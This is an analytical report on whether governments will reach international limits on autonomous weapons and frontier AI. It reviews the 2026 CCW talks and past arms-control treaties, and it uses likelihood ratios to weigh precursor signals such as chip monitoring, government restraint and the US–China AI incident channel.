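A few days after reaching consensus, the governments explained what they thought they had agreed to, and they differed on whether to negotiate a treaty. The consensus alone might have suggested that one would follow. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing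 argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half, as ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the group's text. By November nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to the American magazine Mother Jones, while the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations before the conference in Geneva that month.

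The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority had to keep weakening its proposal until Russia and the United States would accept it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that on the last night, at around 2:00 on 21 November, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of this, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions that allowed negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thoni, also said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

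Governments now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, which may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more negative view (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu and Harjani (2026) had already named geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries as the two main causes of the split. Military use was also growing. Mother Jones notes that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres of an attack. A strict rule could now deprive some armies of a weapon they rely on.

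A two-thirds voting rule might have produced a mandate, since it would have required 86 of the 128 parties, and more countries than that reportedly wanted binding rules. But under the original Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority needed to tighten the cuts also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would give extra weight to the countries that make them, including the ones that objected in Geneva.

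### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments have twice escaped a deadlock in the CCW by negotiating elsewhere (Scharre and Lamberth 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*). A 1980 CCW protocol allowed land mines but restricted where armies could lay them. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries. When the parties returned to the subject in 1995, only 14 supported a ban, and the following year they adopted amended rules that still allowed anti-personnel mines.

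Campaigners met the 14 governments on the sidelines and planned a separate treaty. Canada hosted 75 countries in Ottawa in October 1996 and challenged them to return within about a year to conclude a ban. In 1997, 122 countries signed the ban. States have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million of these mines.

Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Wan and colleagues list four differences from the CCW: the governments committed to a goal before negotiating, gave themselves two years, allowed voting and included campaign groups. In 2008, 94 states signed the resulting ban. Its wording is absolute, but its definition of a cluster munition leaves out several weapons that some negotiating states wanted to keep, including an Australian anti-tank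 shell.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaties still affected outsiders somewhat, because the United States changed its policies on both weapons. But Russia has used both in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Rebecca Crootof, a lawyer whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, doubts that a ban is successful if the states that produce or use the weapon stay out.

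Løvold wants supporters of limits on autonomous weapons to take this route. It could produce a treaty quickly and might make the weapons less respectable. It would do less for frontier AI, because almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China. Observers therefore need to decide in advance whether an agreement without the most capable states would count. For example, the failure of the CCW talks in 1995 was a fairly good sign for a treaty without the main military powers, but a bad sign for one that included them.

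### What the datasets count

Case histories cannot show how often attempts succeed. In an appendix that seems at first to show this, Scharre and Lamberth list more than 40 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban, and judge whether each succeeded. They rate the 1980 land-mine rules as unsuccessful and the 1997 ban as generally successful. The limits on navies between the world wars were short-lived, and the 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities failed.

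In almost every entry, however, governments or rulers had already made a rule or settled into mutual restraint, and Scharre and Lamberth ask whether the rule then changed behaviour. A rare exception is a proposed ban on submarines, which states never ratified. The appendix omits the Baruch Plan, the fissile material cut-off and the biological weapons protocol. It is good evidence about which agreements last, but not about how often negotiations reach one.

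The analysis by Wan and colleagues has the same limitation. They took 128 arms control agreements, dated 1817 to 2021, from an Uppsala University database and sorted them by level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states do. At lower levels, states report on themselves or can only consult one another about their concerns. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. That may be less of a problem than it sounds, because some agreements, such as those setting up a hotline, need little checking.

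Their figures over time are more useful for forecasting. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026, and Wan and colleagues saw no successor in sight that spring.

New START's expiry shows that precursors can remain after governments lose the will to use them. The United States and Russia still had satellites, experienced negotiators and decades of inspection records when their last nuclear limits lapsed. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Egel and Vaynman would put less weight on trust, since they found that rivals have also made agreements in tense periods. On either view, expectations based on the 1990s would be too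 optimistic in 2026.

### Coding eleven cases

A likelihood ratio measures how well a signal distinguishes agreements from failures. It is the share of agreements that the signal preceded, divided by the share of failures that it preceded. A signal with a ratio of 2 is twice as common before agreements as before failures, while one with a ratio of 1 is equally common before both and so doesn't help predict which will follow.

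The table applies this idea to the six agreements and the five failures. It covers the five years before each signature or breakdown. The breakdowns are the commission's vote of December 1946, the conference's failure to revive the cut-off talks in 1999, the Rio conference of June 1992, the American rejection of July 2001 and the Geneva conference of November 2026. The coding is this report's own and comes from no published dataset. A signal counts as present under these conditions:

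- **Crisis:** an event publicly exposed the danger.
- **Science:** experts from countries on opposing sides met on the subject.
- **Restraint:** an important state was holding back on the subject without a binding promise from the others.
- **Monitoring:** existing methods could check most of the limit.
- **Office:** a government or UN body had permanent staff who prepared such agreements.
- **Forum:** governments discussed the measure under a framework convention or in a permanent body.
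- **Trial:** governments tested inspections or signed a smaller agreement on the subject.

| Case | Crisis | Science | Restraint | Monitoring | Office | Forum | Trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreements* | | | | | | | | |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
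| SALT I, 1972 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| *Failures* | | | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Forest convention, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Fissile material cut-off, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
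| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

Several entries are debatable. The test ban gets a "Yes" for a partial deal because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. SALT I gets a "No" for a forum because the superpowers negotiated it between themselves. Autonomous weapons get a "No" for restraint because the American directive on them does not prohibit any. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to 2012, and officials updated it in 2023.

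The crisis entry for autonomous weapons is the most doubtful. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that blamed outdated data in an AI targeting system. But that system advised human officers, so this was not a strike by an autonomous weapon.

The number of precursors does not predict the outcome well. The agreements had an average of 5.5 of the seven precursors, and the failures had 4.6. The fissile material cut-off had all seven and still has no treaty, while SALT I succeeded with four.

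### From counts to probabilities

A framework or standing forum existed before five of the six agreements and four of the five failures. Its likelihood ratio is therefore:

(5 ÷ 6) ÷ (4 ÷ 5) = 0.833 ÷ 0.8 = 1.04

To use a ratio, an observer needs a prior, meaning an estimate of the chance of agreement before seeing the signal. No dataset supplies one, since none counts failed proposals properly. Suppose that the observer starts at 20 percent. The odds of agreement are then 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the observer multiplies them by the ratio:

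0.25 × 1.04 = 0.26

Odds of 0.26 correspond to a probability of 0.26 ÷ 1.26, or about 21 percent. Learning that a forum exists therefore raises the estimate by one percentage point. The next table shows the same calculation for each signal separately.

| Signal | Before agreements | Before failures | Likelihood ratio | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 4 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.83 | 17% |
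| Scientific exchange | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Restraint | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1.67 | 29% |
| Monitoring ability | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 2.08 | 34% |
| Dedicated office | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1.25 | 24% |
| Framework or standing forum | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 1.04 | 21% |
| Trial or partial deal | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1.25 | 24% |

Monitoring ability is the most informative signal in the table, but even when monitoring is possible, agreement remains less likely than not. The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. A sceptic who started at 5 percent would reach only 10 percent after learning that monitoring was possible.

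The absence of a signal can be more informative than its presence. Monitoring ability was missing before one of the six agreements and three of the five failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of (1 ÷ 6) ÷ (3 ÷ 5) = 0.28. That would lower a 20 percent prior probability of agreement to about 6 percent. The one agreement reached without monitoring ability was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a large scale.

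Scientific exchange has a ratio of exactly 1 because experts met before all eleven outcomes, so their meetings could not have helped an observer tell the successes from the failures. Scientists may still have influenced the terms. A stricter definition, such as experts from both sides endorsing the same detection method, might separate the two groups better.

### How far to trust the ratios

With only eleven cases, one doubtful entry can change whether a crisis looks like a bad sign or a good one. If the Minab strike did not count as a crisis for autonomous weapons, the ratio for crises would rise from 0.83 to 1.11. The result for monitoring could also be luck. Seven of the eleven cases had monitoring ability, and if those seven were distributed at random, at least five would fall among the six agreements about 20 percent of the time.

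One common correction for small samples adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the signal and one without. The ratio for monitoring becomes (6 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 7) = 1.75. The correction also prevents absurd results. Every agreement in the table had a dedicated office, so without the correction, the absence of one would reduce the chance of agreement to zero.

The ratios also depend on the choice of cases. The six agreements are famous, and diplomats pursued the five failed proposals seriously enough to leave a record. Many other proposals failed sooner, probably with fewer precursors. Including them would raise most of the ratios, because the signals would be rarer before failures. The ratios are therefore most relevant to an observer who already knows that governments are taking a proposal seriously.

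It is also hard to say when an attempt has failed. Governments could still reach an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Someone making the same table in 1981, twelve years after the first serious proposal for a chemical weapons treaty, would probably have listed it as a failure, but governments signed one in 1993.

Hindsight affects the coding of monitoring most. Each treaty is coded by whether existing methods could check the limits that governments finally signed, but negotiators had already removed the parts that nobody could check, such as underground tests from the test ban and warheads from SALT I. The failures have no final text, so they are coded by everything their supporters asked for. If the test ban and SALT I had to meet that standard, monitoring would have preceded only three of the six agreements, and its ratio would fall from 2.08 to 1.25. An observer at the time could have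 avoided part of this problem by asking whether some useful part of the proposal was already easy to check.

Multiplying the ratios of several signals is correct only if the signals are independent among the agreements and also among the failures, and they plainly are not. A government that wants a treaty sets up an office, sends experts to meetings and agrees to trial inspections, so one decision can produce three signals, and multiplying their ratios counts that decision three times. Because of this overlap, it would be wrong to multiply all seven ratios, which gives 4.7 and would raise a 20 percent prior to 54 percent.

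In the table, all seven signals preceded two of the six agreements and one of the five failures, a ratio of (2 ÷ 6) ÷ (1 ÷ 5) = 1.67. This raises the 20 percent prior to 29 percent instead of 54 percent. Only three cases had all seven signals, too few to make the 29 percent reliable, but the gap shows how much false confidence can come from treating linked signals as separate evidence.

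## Which precursors to track for AI

The likelihood ratios come from negotiations over things such as bombs, poison gas and pollutants. They are useful for AI only if governments would reach an AI agreement in a broadly similar way, which many researchers doubt.

### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the main criticisms of doing so. Most of the criticisms concern real differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but some apply less to comparisons between AI and other subjects of past treaties.

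Ownership is one difference between AI and nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments develop and closely guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and the American armed forces rely on civilian innovation. AI experts are also closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. Still, governments have reached agreements on CFCs and industrial chemicals, which private companies also made. In the ozone talks, the American producers' change of position was one of the better signs that limits were coming. AI companies, however, would have more to lose from a limit than the makers of CFCs and industrial chemicals did.

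AI is also useful almost everywhere, unlike a nuclear missile, which has one purpose. Hatz replies that proposals to control military AI usually target specific capabilities, not the whole technology. In a study included in the review, Hickey draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue that permitted and restricted AI systems must become easier to tell apart. The chemical weapons negotiators did something similar by sorting chemicals by risk. Their task was easier in one respect, because a chemical keeps its properties after inspectors classify it, while a developer can make a model more capable with new tools or further training.

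Critics add that software leaves nothing like a missile to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, answer that governments can count chips, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². No one could keep more than 16 advanced chips, by the standard of Nvidia's H100, outside monitored sites. Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. To reach the prohibited size, 16 chips would need:

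10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

But 390 chips would need only a month. Inspectors would therefore have to find hidden groups of a few hundred chips, which is much harder than finding the thousands that frontier AI requires. According to other work in Hatz's review, chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive, and nuclear history has no parallel to the release of a trained model. So the reply is sound for large training runs but weaker for small ones, and it does not cover models that already exist.

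Speed is a more serious difference. For the six agreements, the median time from first serious proposal to signature was six years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build. Governments could agree on a rule whose numbers they can change later, as they did for ozone. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely go further. Scher and colleagues have written their treaty text in advance, much as American officials drafted the limited test ban a year before they needed it. These measures would save drafting time, but they would not make a reluctant government decide sooner.

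A country that expects to stay ahead may not want any limit. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that talks are complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November 2026, Stanford University's AI100 project, which periodically assesses AI's effects on society, concluded that both countries treat AI as a contest they must win, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

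The nuclear record suggests that such attitudes can change. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be. On this view, agreement may come after rivals have narrowed the gap or the leader feels vulnerable. But if AI systems take over most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which ended in 1949 without an agreement.

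Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even without a close similarity, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Forecasting requires a closer similarity, because a likelihood ratio carries over only if a signal is linked to agreement in roughly the same way in both fields. The past cases are therefore a better guide to which developments to watch than to exact probabilities.

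### Four tests of a good signal

Governments sent many friendly signals about AI in the autumn of 2026. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that safeguards, at least minimal ones, were good. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Russian President Vladimir Putin said the same day that all three leaders broadly agreed that some uses of AI need attention.

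Such remarks are weak evidence because a government can easily make them without meaning to agree. A signal is useful if governments rarely send it unless they mean to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of governments that later sign a limit first praise safeguards, and that 80 percent of those that never sign do so too. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and raises a 20 percent prior to 22 percent. Suppose also that half of the eventual signatories first open a secret site to their rival, and only 5 percent of the other governments do. A visit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10, and raises the same prior to 71 percent. But half of the signatories in this example never open a site before signing, so an observer who waits for a visit will often be surprised by an agreement.

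A good signal also concerns a specific proposed rule. When the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987, negotiators in Geneva knew which part of the draft treaty it was accepting. A promise to keep AI safe is compatible with dozens of rules, including some that would change nothing. Agreeing to a specific limit on the size of training runs would be much more informative, even if the limit was high.

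The signal should come from the states the rule would bind. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but a few states that make them could still refuse to be bound. For frontier AI, the essential parties are the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues would make the first members of their treaty's governing council. A company's pause doesn't count as such a signal unless its government turns the pause into law.

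Finally, a signal is worth more if it is hard for the government to reverse. McNamara describes how expert criticism of voluntary guidelines contributed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which introduced the first binding American safety rules for AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The United States could not have restored its biological weapons nearly as quickly after destroying them.

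No promise, including a treaty, is completely irreversible. Finke examined agreements ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that most explain how a dissatisfied state may leave. For AI, Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. Roughly 70 percent of a sample of 86 international agreements require longer notice. Among early steps, moving chips into monitored sites would be harder to undo than pausing a training run.

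Few signals pass all four tests, and those that do may come late. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons passed them about 29 months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Bush's promise to give up chemical weapons was specific and required a sacrifice, but it came only 20 months before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, after more than two decades of talks.

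### The seven precursors applied to AI

The table defines each precursor in terms that a third party could check. Lead times are approximate and run from the signal to the signing of a later agreement. The ratios come from the eleven historical cases and are based on looser definitions than the criteria here.

| Precursor | AI observable | Strict criterion | Where to find it | Past lead time | Weight (likelihood ratio) | Early December 2026 |
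|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring ability | Test of equipment that checks what AI chips are doing | Equipment detects a hidden training run in a test set by experts from both countries, without exposing the model | Published technical report | 12 years (SALT I) | Track closely (2.08) | No such test reported |
| Restraint | A government gives up an AI capability | The United States or China stops a named activity it could continue, and outsiders can confirm it | Laws, official orders, budgets | 2 to 23 years | Track closely (1.67) | Companies only |
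| Trial or partial deal | Trial inspection or smaller agreement | Both governments test one written procedure and exchange results, or sign a text with defined duties | Trial reports, signed texts | 8 months to 4 years | Weak alone (1.25) | Incident channel announced, no signed text |
| Dedicated office | Unit that prepares AI agreements | Public mandate to negotiate or to research verification, with its own staff and budget | Statutes, budget documents | 2 to 31 years | Weak alone (1.25) | None with this mandate |
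| Framework or standing forum | Talks on a specific limit | Both governments agree to negotiate one limit by a set date | Joint statement or conference decision | 1 to 31 years | Not worth tracking (1.04) | Discussion only |
| Scientific exchange | Joint expert report | Experts appointed by both governments endorse one detection method and state its error rates | Published report | 5 to 10 years | Not worth tracking (1.00) | Panels, no joint method |
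| Crisis | AI incident that endangers both countries | Both governments publicly accept that AI caused it, and one proposes a specific rule within a year | Official statements, negotiating papers | 8 months to 5 years | Not worth tracking (0.83) | Company incidents, no confrontation |

When the two governments publish separately, an observer needs to check both records. For example, the American text on the incident channel is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is on a government website in Beijing.

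"Not worth tracking" applies to routine events, such as another expert meeting or forum session. An event that met one of the strict criteria in those rows would deserve attention. For instance, a dated mandate from Washington and Beijing would be important news, but following every session of the UN Global Dialogue is a poor way to look for one. Crises need no tracking because people are unlikely to miss them. It is more useful to know beforehand which measures officials have already drafted, as they had with the hotline.

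Strict criteria may improve the forecast less than one might hope. In 1993, government experts reported that a combination of measures could strengthen confidence in the biological weapons ban. Their report came close to meeting the criterion for science, but the protocol still failed. Nobody has counted how often the strict criteria are met before agreements and before failures.

Offices and forums have long lead times because they last for decades. The American arms control agency and the Geneva disarmament committee, with its successors, existed before both the hotline and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came 30 years apart. No one could have predicted the timing of either agreement from the existence of these bodies.

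Monitoring ability and restraint by governments have the highest ratios, and both are missing for AI at present. None of the six agreements lacked both, but three of the five failures did: the Baruch Plan, the biological weapons protocol and the talks on autonomous weapons. With the same small-sample correction as for monitoring, the ratio for lacking both is:

(1 ÷ 8) ÷ (4 ÷ 7) = 0.22

This lowers a 20 percent prior to about 5 percent. The figure is rough and depends on which limit governments propose. They could already check a cap on the number of very large data centres much better than a cap on training. A data-centre cap would therefore have better odds, although it would do less to reduce the danger.

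Probably the best sign in the chemical weapons talks came when a government that had been blocking agreement changed its position on a disputed point. The table omits this kind of reversal, which can happen only once there is a proposal to dispute. For AI, an example might be China accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres, or the United States accepting a cap on its own companies' training runs.

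### Two readings of the incident channel

An observer could apply these tests to the AI incident channel. An optimist might expect both governments to use it when relations are bad, as with the 1963 hotline, while a sceptic might expect it to fail like the defence line that Washington and Beijing agreed on in November 2007, which China later cut off or left unanswered.

Opening the channel would do little to settle their disagreement. The Moscow line began operating ten weeks after the agreement was signed, and the defence line with Beijing opened about five months after the two governments agreed on it. Regular meetings would not settle it either. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that the two militaries met on safety at sea in May and November 2026 and agreed on topics for 2027. They first agreed to hold such consultations in 1998, but holding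 them did not ensure that anyone answered the defence line.

A report of a real incident during a dispute would be much more informative. Suppose that the optimist gives the 1963 reading a 70 percent chance and the sceptic gives it 30 percent. They agree on the following invented chances for what each reading would lead to:

| Later observation | Chance if 1963 is the right parallel | Chance if 2007 is | Likelihood ratio | Optimist's 70% becomes | Sceptic's 30% becomes |
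|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel opens by mid-2027 | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 72% | 33% |
| Report during a dispute gets an answer within a day | 60% | 10% | 6.00 | 93% | 72% |
| Report during a dispute gets no answer within a day | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 51% | 16% |

Each row starts again from the original estimates. The opening barely changes either view. After an answer during a dispute, even the sceptic would think the 1963 reading was probably right, while after silence the optimist would give it only an even chance.

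The type of incident reported matters too. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government that wanted the channel only for show would be unlikely to report an accident at one of its own laboratories, because it would be admitting a failure to its main rival. It could much more easily complain about an attack by the other side.

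Outsiders might not learn of a successful exchange for years, because both governments could have reasons to keep it quiet. Failures may become public sooner, as the unanswered calls on the defence line did when an American official complained about them. Silence is therefore weak evidence of either success or failure. In the meantime, laws that require companies to report incidents would be a partial substitute, since they are public and would impose duties on powerful firms. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, so a published rule on confidentiality would be another good sign.

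Even if the optimist is right about the AI channel, limits on AI may not follow. By June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged drafts of a test ban for years and had agreed to send negotiators to Moscow. A prediction that the AI channel will lead to a treaty as quickly should be based on a similar draft, and neither government in that channel is known to have proposed one.

### Signals of decline

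Precursors can also disappear, but a single cancelled meeting is weak evidence that they have. The invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped SALT from opening, but the talks began 15 months later. Missile talks broke down in 1983, but a treaty followed in 1987. China cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

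To avoid reacting to every delay, an observer could use a fixed rule, such as treating the AI dialogue as lapsed if six months pass after a due date with no meeting and no new date. Under this rule, the exchange due in November 2026 could not count as lapsed before the end of May 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could set a new date if the November exchange is missed.

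Trade disputes alone are also weak evidence of decline. Washington announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips only days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, and the leaders met anyway. A harder test may come on 10 January 2027, when the current trade truce expires. If the truce lapses and officials still meet about AI, that would suggest the dialogue is more than a by-product of better relations. It is more likely to be just a by-product if the AI meetings stop too.

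An office can also lose its role long before it closes. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost a third of its budget after the 1972 election but survived until 1999. Cuts to research and the departure of senior staff are earlier warnings than closure. For the US government centre that tests AI models, a simple measure is whether it publishes safety results. It had stopped by August 2026, a bad sign for shared testing standards.

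A government's withdrawal of a pledge can be more informative than the pledge itself. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is so easy to keep that it would be alarming if either government renounced it. A company's withdrawal is harder to interpret. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 but then paused some of its work that summer.

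Formal withdrawal from a treaty is a clearer warning because it comes from the states the treaty binds. McNamara lists several recent cases, including the American withdrawal in 2019 from the 1987 missile treaty and Russia's suspension of New START in 2023. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, so the suspension gave observers about three years' warning. No treaty limits frontier AI, so early signs of decline will mostly be less formal. For example, the AI100 project found that international discussions had shifted from safety towards the economic benefits of AI. Observers could track this shift by comparing the agendas of successive meetings.

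Changes in the technology could also make agreement harder, even if diplomats keep talking. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that AI hardware will spread and that bottlenecks in the chip supply chain will loosen. Either could eventually make reliable monitoring impossible. Signs would include new advanced-chip factories in countries outside the current supply chain, and frontier models trained on far fewer chips. Governments can reopen a lapsed dialogue within months, but regaining control of chips that had already spread would be much harder.
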